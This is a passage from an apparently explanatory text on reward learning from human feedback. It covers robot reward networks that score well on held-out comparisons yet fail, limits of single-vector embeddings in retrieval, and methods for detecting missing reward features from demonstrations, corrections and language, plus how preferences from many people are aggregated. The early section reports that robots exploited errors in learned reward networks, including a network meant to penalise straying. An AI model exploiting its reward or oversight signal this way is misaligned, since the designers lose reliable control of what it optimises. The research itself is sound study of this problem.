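More data helped in some tasks. Success at feeding rose from 6% with 780 comparisons to 44% with 7,140 and 60% with the full set, but success never got above 10% at reaching or about 1% at scratching. In a fourth task, where the true reward depended almost entirely on forward speed, 7,140 comparisons were enough for the learned reward to roughly agree with the true one. Larger networks steadily improved results only for feeding with the largest dataset.

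Tien and colleagues tried asking about the robot's new behaviour, which should help more because comparisons that include a spinning arm would expose the mistake. They added comparisons with ten trajectories from the latest policy in each of 50 rounds, but performance stayed poor. They describe the test as preliminary, so it doesn't settle whether better-chosen questions would work. They also tried penalising the robot for leaving the states covered by the original comparisons, which made performance worse. Such a penalty can help in theory, but here a second network estimated how far the robot had strayed, and the robot exploited that network's errors too.

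What worked best was the designer's knowledge. Removing irrelevant inputs greatly improved the reaching robot. In the scratching task, adding a single feature that recorded whether the robot had just scratched successfully brought a large improvement, although the network already had all the measurements needed to compute it. A feature can thus be useful even when it adds no information, because it makes the right explanation easier to find. (Bobu and colleagues build on this by having people teach features separately from the reward.)

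These experiments used small networks and simulated preferences, so we can infer little about larger systems from their success rates. But they do show that high accuracy on unseen comparisons is weak evidence that a network has learned the right reward, if those comparisons come from the same kinds of behaviour as the training data.

### How many rankings can an embedding express?

Even a perfectly trained embedding has a limit if the final score is linear. Suppose a recommender stores a few numbers for each item and computes each user's score for an item as a weighted sum of those numbers. Only the weights differ between users.

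With one number per item, a positive weight ranks the items in one order and a negative weight reverses it. Three items have six possible orders, so the system can express only two of them, and neither puts the middle item first. With two numbers per item, the items are points on a plane and a user's weights are a direction across it. As the direction turns, two items swap places in the ranking each time it passes through a right angle to the line joining them. Four items form six pairs, and each pair swaps twice in a full turn, so the system can express at most 12 of the 24 orders. For ten items, the maximum is 90 out of more than 3.6 million. Three numbers per item are enough to express all the orders of four items, and in general n items need at most n − 1 numbers each.

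This limit comes from the form of the score, not from lost information. As long as the items have different numbers, a nonlinear score can put the middle one first. Designers often choose linear scores because they let a computer quickly search a huge collection for the items that best match a user or query.

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, study the corresponding problem for search engines. Each document and each query is a vector of length one with d numbers, and the score is their dot product. Suppose that for every possible set of k documents out of n, some query scores all k above all the others by at least 2γ. Then

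d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of such sets. The proof counts how many queries can fit in the space. Queries for different sets must be at least 2γ apart, so balls of radius γ around them do not overlap. All the balls fit inside one of radius 1 + γ, whose volume is (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ times that of a small ball, so there cannot be more than that many sets.

With γ = 0.1 and a million documents, the formula requires at least 12 dimensions for sets of two, 52 for sets of ten and 425 for sets of a hundred. Current embeddings commonly have around a thousand dimensions, so they easily meet the bound for small sets.

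Weller and colleagues built a dataset called LIMIT to test real models. Each of its 50,000 documents lists things that a fictional person likes, and each of its 1,000 queries asks who likes one particular thing. Every query has two correct answers, which always come from the same set of 46 documents. The queries cover nearly all of the 1,035 possible pairs of those documents.

The best single-vector models, with up to 4,096 dimensions, struggled to place even 20% of the correct documents among their top 100 results. In a smaller version of the test, with only the 46 relevant documents to search, they found fewer than 60% of the correct answers in their top two. When the researchers optimised the vectors directly, without requiring a model to compute them from text, 12 dimensions were enough to solve this smaller version perfectly, so dimension alone cannot explain why models with thousands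 of dimensions fail. Training on similar examples only raised the share of correct documents in the top ten from near zero to at most 2.8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that read all 46 documents and the queries together, answered every query correctly.

### Is dimension the real obstacle?

Later work suggests that vectors need fewer dimensions than Weller and colleagues' experiments implied. They had also optimised vectors directly for larger collections and extrapolated that 4,096 dimensions would be too few to cover all pairs beyond about 250 million documents. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, repeated this kind of experiment with a different training loss. The number of dimensions needed for pairs stayed close to five, almost regardless of the number of documents. Five is the theoretical minimum for pairs in large collections,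 so much of the apparent need for more dimensions came from the training method.

Embeddings this small can be fragile, because the gap between relevant and irrelevant documents may be tiny. Bangachev and colleagues therefore also ask how many dimensions give the largest possible gap. That number grows in proportion to k·log(n/k), so making a collection a thousand times larger adds only a fixed number of dimensions for each document in the set.

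They also show that the largest achievable margin γ shrinks to about 1/(2√k) when all queries use the same cut-off score. For sets of a hundred, this is 0.05. Averaging over all the ways of splitting 200 documents in half shows that giving each query its own cut-off cannot raise the margin above 1/√(2k − 1), or about 0.07. A margin of 0.1 is therefore impossible in any number of dimensions, although 425 dimensions is still a valid lower bound for it.

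For ordinary searches, learning seems to be the larger problem. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) finds that models often perform far below what the arrangement of their document vectors would allow, on realistic benchmarks too. It also proves that, in some cases, finding a query encoder with useful accuracy is hard for a broad class of algorithms that learn from statistical averages over the data, so training may miss a good encoder even when one exists.

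But some patterns of relevance are too complex for single vectors of any practical size. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Garg and Shiragur, 2026) constructs a family of queries and documents for which single vectors must grow exponentially, while several vectors per document need only polynomial size. On a benchmark based on this construction, further training improved multi-vector models substantially but single-vector models only slightly.

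A recommender needs to express only the rankings its users hold, not every possible ranking. If a few underlying tastes explain most people's choices, a short embedding can work well for most users. But it may be unable to express the preferences of someone with an unusual combination of tastes, even if the catalogue contains every item she likes and the system has recorded all her choices.

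## How can a learner detect that a feature is missing?

A learner can check whether any of its rewards explains a person's behaviour well, even though it cannot search for a feature it has no way to compute. Ordinary Bayesian learning does not include this check, because Bayes' rule compares hypotheses only with one another. It can therefore favour one hypothesis even when all of them explain the behaviour poorly. The learner in the earlier example reached odds of more than 8,000 to 1 in favour of a wrong laptop weight for this reason.

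*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) proposed a check based on how irrational the person appears. If her behaviour is close to the best possible under some reward the learner can represent, that reward may be the one she has in mind. If her behaviour is far from the best under every such reward, then either she is acting almost at random or she wants something the feature set can't express. People who guide a robot arm with care rarely act at random, so in the second case a feature is probably missing.

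Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, used a simpler form of this idea. In their model, a robot obeys a person's order only if the order is best under its current estimate of her reward. Suppose three actions have feature values (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). Any weights that favour the second action over the first favour the third even more, so no weights make the second action the single best one. If she orders it anyway, she has made a mistake or cares about something the features don't capture. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot using the most likely weights (with a generous cap on their size) will follow a person's first order exactly when some weights make that order the best choice. Disobeying first orders is therefore a sign of missing features. A robot that doesn't check for this sign obeys less than it should, because it treats orders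 it can't explain as errors.

### Inferring the weights and β together

An order can either be explained or not, but most behaviour fits a reward to some degree, which the Boltzmann model represents with β. Most methods fix β in advance, often at 1. Bobu and colleagues instead infer it along with the weights. In later work they call the inferred β situational confidence, because it indicates how well the robot's feature set can explain the input it receives.

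An invented example shows the difference this makes. A user guides the arm along a route that keeps the cup away from her face. The robot compares four possible routes under two hypotheses about her. If she cares about the laptop, the routes score 0, −1, −2 and −3, and hers scores −2. If she cares about height, the routes have the same four scores in a different order, and hers scores −3, the worst. With β fixed at 1, both hypotheses explain her choice badly, giving it probabilities of 8.7% and 3.2%. But the first probability is 2.7 times the second, so after five such demonstrations the robot assigns more than 99% probability to the hypothesis that she cares about the laptop.

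Now let β be either 1 or 0.01, with all four combinations of β and hypothesis equally likely at the start. At β = 0.01, choices are almost random, so each hypothesis gives her route a probability of about 25%. After five demonstrations, the robot is 99.7% sure that β is 0.01 and only 51% sure that she cares about the laptop. The low β shows that neither hypothesis explains her route.

This works only if every weight vector has the same length, because scaling the weights has the same effect as scaling β. If the weights could be any size, the robot could account for her behaviour with a β of 1 and tiny weights, and a high β would no longer mean that the features explain her behaviour. Even with the length fixed, the value of β depends on the units of the features, so no single threshold for a low β works for every robot. Bobu and colleagues suggest setting the threshold with a few simulated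 demonstrations whose purpose the designer knows.

In their 2020 paper, they ran this inference on recorded demonstrations. The known features were efficiency (the sum of squared speeds), distance from the table and closeness to the laptop. Each weight could be 0, 0.5 or 1, and rescaling left 19 distinct combinations of weights. β could take nine values from 0.01 to 100. The Boltzmann formula requires a sum over every route the person could have taken, which they replaced with a sum over 1,500 routes, each optimised for a random choice of weights. They admit that this shortcut has no theoretical justification but say it worked well in practice. For each demonstration, the software multiplies its belief in each combination of weights and β by the probability of the demonstration under that combination, then normalises the results.

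After a simulated perfect demonstration of keeping the cup near the table, the robot placed most of its belief on the right weights and the highest β. After an equally perfect demonstration of keeping the cup away from the user's body, for which it had no feature, the robot spread its belief almost evenly over all 19 combinations of weights at the lowest values of β.

### A faster estimate from a single push

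Corrections need a faster method because the robot has to respond while the arm is moving, and the grid is too slow with even a few continuous features. Bobu and colleagues therefore estimate β first, without considering the weights.

In this model, the person first decides what feature totals she wants and then picks a push that produces them, preferring small pushes to large ones. Pushes that have the same effect on the known features give the same reward from those features, so that reward cancels out of the Boltzmann formula and only effort remains. Among these pushes, the probability that she picks a push u is proportional to exp(−βλ‖u‖²), where ‖u‖² is the push's squared size and λ is the weight on effort.

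Let u* be the smallest of those pushes. Approximating the comparison by a bell curve centred on u* gives the logarithm of the probability as

(k/2)·log β − βλ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²) + a constant

where k is the number of dimensions of the push, which is seven for an arm with seven joints. The first term grows with β, because a more rational person's pushes cluster more tightly around u*. The second term falls as β grows, and it falls faster the more effort she wasted. The two effects balance at

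β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

If k = 7, λ = 0.5 and her push has a squared size of 10, the estimate depends on the squared size of the smallest equivalent push. When that is 9, the estimate is 7/(2 × 0.5 × (10 − 9)) = 7. When it is 3, the estimate is 7/(2 × 0.5 × (10 − 3)) = 1.

Suppose the user pushes the arm sideways, away from her body, and the arm happens to sink by two centimetres. Height is one of the robot's features, so the robot could interpret the push as a request to carry the cup lower. But a light push straight down would have lowered the arm just as much, so most of her effort would have been wasted if she wanted to change the height. The low β suggests that she was trying to change something else.

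The next step is to decide how much to learn from the push. The researchers collected practice corrections from people whom they had told what to correct, so they knew in each case whether the robot had the relevant feature. This gave them one distribution of β for explained corrections and another for unexplained ones. When a new push arrives, the software compares its β with both and updates the weights by

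new w = old w + α·p·(Φ(deformed route) − Φ(original route))

Here α is the learning rate and p is the estimated probability that the known features explain the push. The value of p depends on β and on how well each explanation fits the changed feature totals. When p = 1, the weights update as usual, and when p = 0, they do not change. Changing λ rescales the practice estimates and the new ones alike, so its exact value matters little, and a β of 7 is high or low only relative to the practice data. But someone has to collect that data and tune the rest of the calculation, and Bobu and colleagues had not found a way to automate this.

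### Tests with people

Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to demonstrate a task by guiding a seven-jointed arm by hand as it carried a coffee cup from a cupboard shelf, across a laptop, to just above a table. In the first scenario, they asked people to protect the laptop, which the robot had a feature for. Ten of the 12 demonstrations led to high confidence in the right weights. Combining all 12 raised that confidence further, but the most likely β was only about 1, compared with about 100 for one good demonstration, because two people had guided the arm too close to the laptop.

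In the second scenario, people kept the cup away from their own bodies, and the robot had no feature for that. Each demonstration left the robot with low confidence in every combination of weights, and combining the demonstrations moved even more of its belief to the lowest β. More data therefore strengthened the evidence that no combination of weights fitted, whereas it had made the fixed-β learner more confident in a wrong answer.

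A third scenario produced something closer to a false alarm. People had to keep the cup near the table, and the robot had a feature for this, which added up the distance from the table over the whole route. The best route by that measure drops straight to the table and then slides along it. Most people naturally lowered the cup gradually, so single demonstrations looked inefficient and didn't clearly show which weights were right. The 12 demonstrations together identified the right weights with reasonably high confidence.

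Bobu and colleagues tested the method for corrections in two steps. In the first, 12 people each gave the moving arm single pushes to change its distance from the table, its distance from their body or the angle of the cup, while the robot did no learning. The researchers then calculated what β would have been with different features left out of the robot's set. β was significantly higher when the robot had the feature the person was correcting (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017), and close to zero when it didn't. This compares averages, so it doesn't measure how often a robot would misjudge a single push. Even when the robot had the relevant feature, β varied widely, because some people pushed more efficiently than others.

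The unexplained pushes still changed the known features noticeably, enough to mislead a learner that treats every push as a correction to those features. In one example from the paper, a woman pushes the arm away from herself, but this also changes the arm's distance from the table, and the robot wrongly learns to move closer to the table. In another, from the 2020 paper, a person keeps turning the cup upright while the robot has a feature only for the table. With β fixed, the weight on table distance changes with each push, and the arm's path starts to oscillate.

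The second step was a user study in which another 12 people corrected the robot as it learned. In a 2×2 design, β was either fixed or estimated, and the feature that needed correcting was either known or missing. In two tasks the arm carried the cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. Participants first saw the robot's faulty route and then the one they should teach. When the feature was missing, the researchers also asked them to undo any other unwanted changes. The main measure was regret, the gap between the feature totals of the ideal route and the robot's route.

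| | Feature known | Feature missing |
|---|---|---|
| Regret with estimated β, compared with fixed β | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) | Significantly lower (p = 0.001) |
| Total movement of the weights while learning | No significant difference (p = 0.1584) | Significantly lower (p = 0.0025) |

Estimating β thus prevented some of the harm and had no measurable downside when the features were adequate. In a survey, participants reported less unintended learning with the estimated β (p = 0.0046). They saw no significant difference in how well the robot completed the task or understood what they wanted, which makes sense because neither method could teach the robot the missing feature.

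These studies were small, and the participants in the corrections study came from a university campus and mostly had technical backgrounds. The researchers also told people which single property to care about. A user at home who cares about height, the laptop and her face at once would give a weaker signal that a feature is missing, because the known features would explain part of what she does.

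### When a known feature hides the missing one

The method's main failure came from the fourth scenario with demonstrations. People again kept the cup away from their bodies, but they now sat in a different place, where some routes that avoided them also avoided the laptop. For one of these routes, the software inferred a high β, indicating high confidence, for the weights that consider only the laptop, so the robot learned the wrong reward.

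A missing feature can go undetected because of the same correlation that inflated the laptop weight to 0.76 in the earlier example. If distance from the laptop predicts what the user does as well as distance from her body would, her behaviour looks rational and β stays high. So although a low β is evidence that something may be missing, a high β doesn't show that the feature set is complete.

Other participants in the same scenario took a short path past themselves and ignored the laptop. Their demonstrations gave low confidence in every combination of weights. When all 12 demonstrations were combined, the varied behaviour weakened the wrong explanation, that people were protecting the laptop. Confidence was lower than when people really were protecting it, though that explanation still had a slight lead.

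*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) suggests separating features that change together by moving the objects and keeping the arm's motion the same. When a person drags an arm away from a laptop, she also lengthens its path, changes its posture and moves it relative to the table edge. Any of these could be the reason for her correction. If she moves the laptop instead and the arm repeats the same motion, only the laptop can explain her correction.

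They tested this with a cup next to the laptop, where only the laptop mattered. When the arm moved in the examples, none of their models could tell which of the two objects mattered. When the laptop moved instead, one model, which received each object's type and its position relative to the gripper, learned a feature close to the true one. Two graph networks marked too wide an area as dangerous, and an older method, which received only the objects' positions, could not link the feature to the laptop. The researchers produced all the examples themselves and have not yet run a user study. The approach depends on the software tracking the object that matters, so it can correct a feature linked to the wrong object but won't reveal something the robot can't perceive.

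### Why richer hypothesis spaces make detection harder

Giving the learner more features, or a neural network, makes it less likely that a feature is missing. It also makes a missing feature harder to detect, because a flexible learner can nearly always find some reward that explains what it has seen.

Suppose that each hypothesis has a 5% chance of fitting an unrelated demonstration by accident, independently of the others. With 19 hypotheses, the chance that at least one fits is 62%, and with 1,000, at least one is practically certain to fit. But a hypothesis has to fit all the demonstrations. With three unrelated demonstrations, the chance that at least one hypothesis fits them all is about 0.2% for 19 hypotheses and 12% for 1,000. With five, it is about 0.03% even for 1,000.

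With a richer hypothesis space, a learner needs more data to detect misspecification. In *Detecting Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Robot Learning from Human Input*, Bobu and colleagues (2020) stress that the data must also be diverse. A dozen demonstrations with the user in the same chair and the laptop in the same place may be little more useful than one. In an extreme case, Tien and colleagues trained reward networks that predicted more than 90% of unseen comparisons correctly, so the simulated preferences would have looked well explained, yet the robots trained on those networks mostly failed. Nobody has worked out how much data is enough, and Bobu and colleagues leave that question for later research.

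A low β also has more than one possible cause. The Boltzmann model may be a poor description of how the person chooses, as with the people who lowered the cup gradually, and the method can't distinguish that from a missing feature. (Estimating a separate β for each feature helps with people who disturb one feature by accident while correcting another.)

### Comparisons need a different check

β can miss a missing feature entirely when the feedback consists of comparisons. Recall that routes A and C, which differ only in how close they come to the user's face, are equally likely under any weights. The same holds for any β, so her firm preference for A lowers the robot's confidence no more than a coin toss would.

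The robot can still detect the preference by asking her about A and C repeatedly. If the model is right, the chance that ten answers all agree is 2 in 1,024, or about 0.2%. Ten identical answers would therefore be strong evidence that the routes differ in some way that matters to her, provided she isn't just repeating her first answer. Most robots would never ask, because methods that choose the most informative question avoid pairs that have identical features in the model.

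Statisticians have developed tests of whether comparison data fit a model. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) considers data in which each comparison records by how much one item beats another. The model gives every item a score, and the average margin between two items should equal the difference in their scores. If A beats B by 1 and B beats C by 1, then A should beat C by 2. The tests add up the squared gaps between the observed margins and the fitted ones. The tests detect a problem only when the data include a group of three items whose margins don't add up in this way. Singh and Davidov found such groups in results from American professional basketball.

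A missing feature need not make a person's answers inconsistent. The cup user has one fixed score for each route, which depends on height, the laptop and her face, so her answers would pass a test of whether any set of scores fits them. That test doesn't show whether scores built from the robot's own features fit. To test that, the robot could fit a separate score to each route and check whether these scores predict her answers much better than the feature-based reward does. A large gap would show that the reward model is inadequate, but not whether it lacks a feature or combines the right features in the wrong form.

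### What should the robot do when confidence is low?

Bobu and colleagues discuss several responses. The simplest is to ignore any input whose most likely β is below a threshold under every combination of weights. This suits a robot that already does its task acceptably and accepts adjustments where it can. But if the robot learns nothing from a push, the arm returns to its old route once the user lets go, and she has to push again every time the cup comes near her face. Ignoring her is a poor choice if the missing feature concerns safety.

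The robot can also learn less from input it explains less well. The corrections method uses p to do this, which avoids a sharp cut-off. If the user pushes the cup both down and away from herself, the robot can still learn something about height. But small errors add up. If p is 0.1, ten similar unexplained pushes shift the weights about as far as one push would with the usual update.

Stopping to ask is the most disruptive response, and it makes most sense where misunderstanding the task would be serious, such as when a person and a robot carry something together. It is also the only one of the three that could lead to the missing feature being added. The question must be open-ended, because a low β doesn't show what is missing. A robot that asked after every clumsy push would soon annoy people. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025)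 describes weighing the information expected from an answer against the disruption of asking, and asking only when the information is worth more.

As another option for future work, Bobu suggests switching to a more expressive hypothesis space when confidence is very low. The robot would then use simple features most of the time and turn to a flexible model, which needs more data, only when the simple one fails. The flexible model would have the detection problem described above.

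### Handing control back to the user

When a person is already steering the robot, the robot can also stop helping. In shared autonomy, a person moves a robot arm with a joystick or keyboard while software predicts her goal and adds its own movements. Helping with the wrong task is worse than not helping, because she then has to counteract those movements.

Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, estimate a separate β for each task the software knows. They represent a task by a cost, which is a reward with its sign reversed. The extra cost of the user's movements is the cost so far plus the cheapest way to finish, minus the cost of the best complete route. After t time steps, leaving aside a small correction term,

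β = t·k / (2 × extra cost)

The user's share of control is 1/β, capped at 100%. Suppose t = 10 and k = 7. If the extra cost for the most likely task is 5, β is 7 and the user keeps about 14% of the control. If the extra cost is 50, β is 0.7 and the user has full control. The formula for β includes t because even a user doing a known task makes more small errors as time goes on.

They compared this confidence-based method with one that uses the ordinary belief about which task the user is doing. In a simulation, the arm moved along the best route to a goal that wasn't on the software's list. That route was improbable under both listed goals, but less so under one. Because the beliefs must sum to 100%, the belief in that goal quickly rose to nearly 100%, which would have taken all control away from the user. The β for that goal stayed low, so the confidence-based method would have left her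 in control.

If β is below a threshold for every known task, the software asks for demonstrations, uses IRL to learn a cost for the new task and adds it to the list. Zurek and colleagues tested this cycle with 11 people who steered a simulated arm from a keyboard. The tasks were reaching a known goal, reaching an unknown goal and pouring from a cup at an unknown place. Before any demonstrations of the two unknown tasks, people made smaller errors (p = 0.005) and pressed fewer keys (p = 0.0005) on them than with an earlier method that always assumed one of the known goals. The new method was then about as good as no assistance, as one would expect if the user had full control. After five demonstrations of each new task, it reduced key presses compared with no assistance. It also made pouring more efficient, but it didn't improve accuracy or efficiency on the simpler task of reaching the unknown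 goal.

A very erratic user doing a familiar task could still look like someone doing a new one. The software here also lacks a whole task, which is a broader gap than a missing feature. Demonstrations can fill that gap only if the inputs to the new cost function include whatever matters to the user.

### Detecting a missing feature from words

Some recent work detects underspecified features rather than missing ones. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker and colleagues measure how much each feature varies between demonstrations. The robot then tells the user which features it is unsure about and asks for demonstrations that address them. The calculation needs a value for every feature it examines, so it can't find a feature outside the robot's set. Their follow-up on choosing better questions likewise assumes that the robot starts with a set of candidate features.

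*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) uses what the user says to detect features missing from the robot's current set. Its system, FLEX, gives a language model the current features and the user's correction, such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" The model answers yes or no to whether those features capture the correction. If the answer is no, it proposes a new feature and writes code to compute it.

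This avoids the main weakness of β. If the user says "keep the cup away from my face", she identifies the feature directly, even if her routes also happened to avoid the laptop. One correction can also be enough, whereas β might need several varied demonstrations.

In a simulated grid where the only fault was a missing feature, FLEX learned a reward that produced the best possible behaviour, a score of 1.00. When the same language model rewrote the whole feature list in one step, the score was 0.64. These scores measure the robot's final behaviour, and the paper doesn't report how often the yes-or-no judgement was right. FLEX also treats every correction as information about which features matter, so "stay even further away from the laptop" has no direct effect on the laptop's weight.

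FLEX relies on a language model's common sense, which works for widely shared concerns such as keeping coffee away from electronics. According to the paper, this fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences. It also doesn't help when a user corrects the robot without speaking. The robot can still estimate β from a push by someone who can't say what bothers her, but it won't know what she meant.

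## What else makes feedback look inconsistent?

A user's feedback can fit every available reward poorly even when the robot's features are complete. She may make random errors, or concentrate on the cup's angle and forget about the laptop. Members of a household may want different things, and one person's preferences may change over time. A robot that mistakes any of these for a missing feature will ask people to teach it a feature it doesn't need.

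### Options that tie on every known feature

The test from the last section, which asks repeatedly about two routes that tie on height and laptop distance, also helps to tell these explanations apart. The robot should space the repeats among other questions and swap which route appears on the left. If the user has no preference, she will pick the same route in eight out of eight repeats only about 0.8% of the time (2 in 256), so a steady preference suggests that something outside the feature set matters to her.

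The rival explanations don't predict a steady preference here. Random slips favour neither route. A user who forgets about the laptop loses nothing, because both routes are equally far from it. Two people who weight height and laptop distance differently would each still score the routes equally, as would one person whose weights have changed since March. These explanations leave other signs:

| Explanation | One person's answers on a tied pair | Other signs | What helps |
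|---|---|---|---|
| Missing feature | Steady | Low situational confidence, unless a known feature hides the problem | A new feature |
| Random error | Mixed | Answers to other repeated questions also vary | More feedback |
| Divided attention | Mixed | One known feature varies widely between demonstrations | Questions about that feature |
| Disagreement between people | Mixed | Each person is consistent on other questions, but people differ | Separate rewards, or an explicit rule for combining them |
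| Changing preferences | Mixed | Early and late answers fit different weights | Giving recent feedback more weight |

The two routes should have the same feature values at every step, not just the same totals, because a nonlinear reward could distinguish routes with equal totals. The robot should keep each person's answers separate. If half the household always picks one route and half always picks the other, the pooled answers look random even though everyone cares about the missing feature.

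Mixed answers don't show that the feature set is complete. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot responses twice, three days apart. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons, but in only 17 of the 29 where their first preference had been slight. People who picked the response they really preferred 80% of the time would give the same answer twice in 68% of comparisons, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Someone that inconsistent would give eight identical answers only about 17% of the time, so the test would usually miss her preference. Consistency also depends on the question. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale, and no repeated rating changed by more than one point.

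The robot also can't deliberately pick routes that differ in distance from the user, because it doesn't compute that distance. It can only try various pairs of tied routes, some of which may differ in a way she cares about.

### Did she not care, or not pay attention?

When a known feature varies a lot between demonstrations, the robot needs to find out whether the user was indifferent to it or just wasn't attending to it. The method that Merker and colleagues published in May 2026 gives each feature its own rationality parameter:

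P(ξ) ∝ exp(β₁w₁Φ₁(ξ) + β₂w₂Φ₂(ξ) + … + βₖwₖΦₖ(ξ))

Here Φᵢ(ξ) is the total of feature i over the trajectory, wᵢ is its weight, and βᵢ describes how reliably her demonstrations reflect that weight. The formula contains βᵢ and wᵢ only as a product, so the demonstrations alone can't show whether she was indifferent to the laptop (w is zero) or inattentive (β is close to zero).

The software calculates the variance of each feature across the initial demonstrations. A variance that is high for one feature may be normal for another, so the software compares each variance with those from simulated demonstrators who either pursue or ignore the feature. Suppose the observed variance in laptop distance is eight times as likely among demonstrators who ignore that feature as among those who pursue it. If the two possibilities were equally likely beforehand, there is now an 89% chance that the laptop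 feature is underspecified.

The software does this calculation for every possible set of underspecified features and picks the most probable set. It first uses a language model to identify which features matter for the task, so that the robot doesn't ask about an apple on the table. The robot then tells the user, for example, that it is unsure how to handle distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations that focus on it.

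Finally, the software fits one set of weights to all the demonstrations but uses different values of β for the two batches. In the first batch, β is low for the laptop and high for the other features, and in the second it is the reverse. The change in β breaks the tie because the user now knows that the robot is asking about the laptop, so the software treats her behaviour towards it as evidence about its weight.

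A simulated robot arm carried a coffee cup. Its software had features for the laptop, the table, a person and the cup's tilt. Simulated users gave ten demonstrations that ignored one or two of these features, then up to five more in response to the robot's requests. The method recovered the reward better than asking about features at random, whichever single feature the users had ignored. The advantage usually held with two ignored features, though its size varied. When the ignored feature was height above the table, the robot did well even before asking, because routes that were good on the other three features tended to be good on that one too.

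In the user study, 12 people each gave corrective demonstrations to a real robot arm under three conditions: with no guidance, after watching the robot perform the task badly, and after the robot named the feature it was uncertain about. The true reward of the behaviour the robot learned, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.021 on average when the robot named the feature. It fell by 0.018 with no guidance and by 0.016 after people watched the robot.

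Most of this benefit seems to come from the robot knowing what people were attending to, rather than from better demonstrations. When Merker and colleagues fitted the same guided demonstrations without the separate values of β, the reward fell by 0.017. When they assumed the right pattern of attention in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. People did follow the guidance and controlled the other features less tightly as a result. But some took "uncertain about distance to the laptop" as a request to show a safe working distance, while others kept the cup as far away as they could.

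The study also did not test the hardest part of the problem, which is whether the method can tell indifference from inattention in real people. The researchers told every participant that all four features mattered, so nobody was indifferent, and the robot always named the right feature. Merker and colleagues suggest that a future version could ask whether a feature matters before requesting demonstrations.

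### Comparisons that target the gap

Asking for more demonstrations means more work for someone who has already struggled to demonstrate everything at once. In their October 2026 follow-up, Merker and colleagues instead have the robot show her pairs of trajectories, so she only has to choose between them.

Standard active learning starts from the belief learned from the demonstrations and picks the question whose answer should be most informative. If the user neglected the laptop, the robot may be confidently wrong about it and have to use its first questions to correct the mistake. The follow-up method edits the belief before asking anything. It keeps what the robot learned from the demonstrations about features the user attended to, erases what it seemed to learn about underspecified features, and moves the weights of irrelevant features towards zero. This edited belief is called an informed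 prior. Under the usual rule, the robot then tends to ask about pairs that differ on the underspecified features, because most of the remaining uncertainty is there.

In simulations of two carrying tasks, the informed prior gave 13.0% more reward than standard active learning after 5 questions and 11.3% more after 10, averaged over 20 combinations of task and underspecified features. The biggest gain was 30.8%, after four questions. But if the software wrongly labels a feature as underspecified, it discards good evidence and performs worse until the answers to its questions replace that evidence.

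The robot can also tell the user which feature to focus on when she compares the trajectories. In simulations with one underspecified feature, this helped at first, but performance later declined. The robot learned about the laptop from her answers, but not how to balance it against the other features.

Another 12 people tried the informed prior and the explanations, separately and together, answering ten questions for each of two tasks. Each improved the learned reward (p < 0.001), and the combination worked best. The explanations also made the questions easier to answer, although participants didn't clearly prefer having them. One person wasn't sure how much to prioritise the named feature over the rest. The software received the true list of underspecified features, and a simulated user provided the flawed initial demonstrations, so the study tested how well the robot asks questions once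 it has the correct list.

Neither method can find a feature outside the candidate set, and the language model only removes irrelevant candidates. A missing feature could also lead to a wrong diagnosis. For example, if distance from people is missing and the user swerves to avoid people who sit in different places, her distance from the laptop will vary too, and the robot may ask about the laptop.

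### When the answers come from many people

Feedback for chatbots usually comes from many people, and the reward model's inputs don't identify who gave which answer. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) treat the rater's identity as an example of hidden context, which is anything that affects the feedback but isn't an input to the learned reward. Their other examples include the date, the instructions a rater was following and momentary errors of judgment. Hidden context is broader than a missing feature because it can describe the rater as well as the option she judges.

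One of their examples is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for college. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility from seeing this information and the other 20% gain 20 units. Including it adds 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 units on average. But if everyone answers according to their own interest, 80% of comparisons favour leaving it out, and the reward model will score responses without it higher. Collecting more comparisons from the same population won't change that.

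With more than two options, the result isn't a simple majority vote either. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. If everyone compares every pair, the results are:

| | Against red | Against blue | Against green | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
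| Red | – | 40% | 100% | 70% |
| Blue | 60% | – | 60% | 60% |
| Green | 0% | 40% | – | 20% |

The average in the last column is the Borda count, named after a voting rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry model trained on pooled comparisons ranks options in this order. Red therefore gets the highest score, although three of the five people like blue best.

This happens because training adjusts the scores until each option's predicted wins match its actual wins. If the model predicts too few wins for red, for example, raising red's score improves the fit. An option that wins more often overall must therefore have a higher score. For these five people, the fitted scores are about 1.55 for red, 1.24 for blue and 0 for green. With these scores, the model predicts that red beats blue 58% of the time, but red actually wins 40% of the time. No set of scores can match all three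 percentages, so the model gets the individual comparisons wrong even though it matches each option's total wins.

This outcome depends on choices that may look like technical details. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that developers often replace individual answers with the majority's answer before training. In the example, that makes blue the winner, because it beats each of the other colours by three votes to two. Adding near-duplicates can also change the winner. If the designer adds three more shades of red that people can't tell apart, each red wins half its comparisons with the other reds, so its average falls to 58%. Blue then comes first because its average stays at 60%. Chatbot responses have the same problem, since the same answer can appear in many paraphrases.

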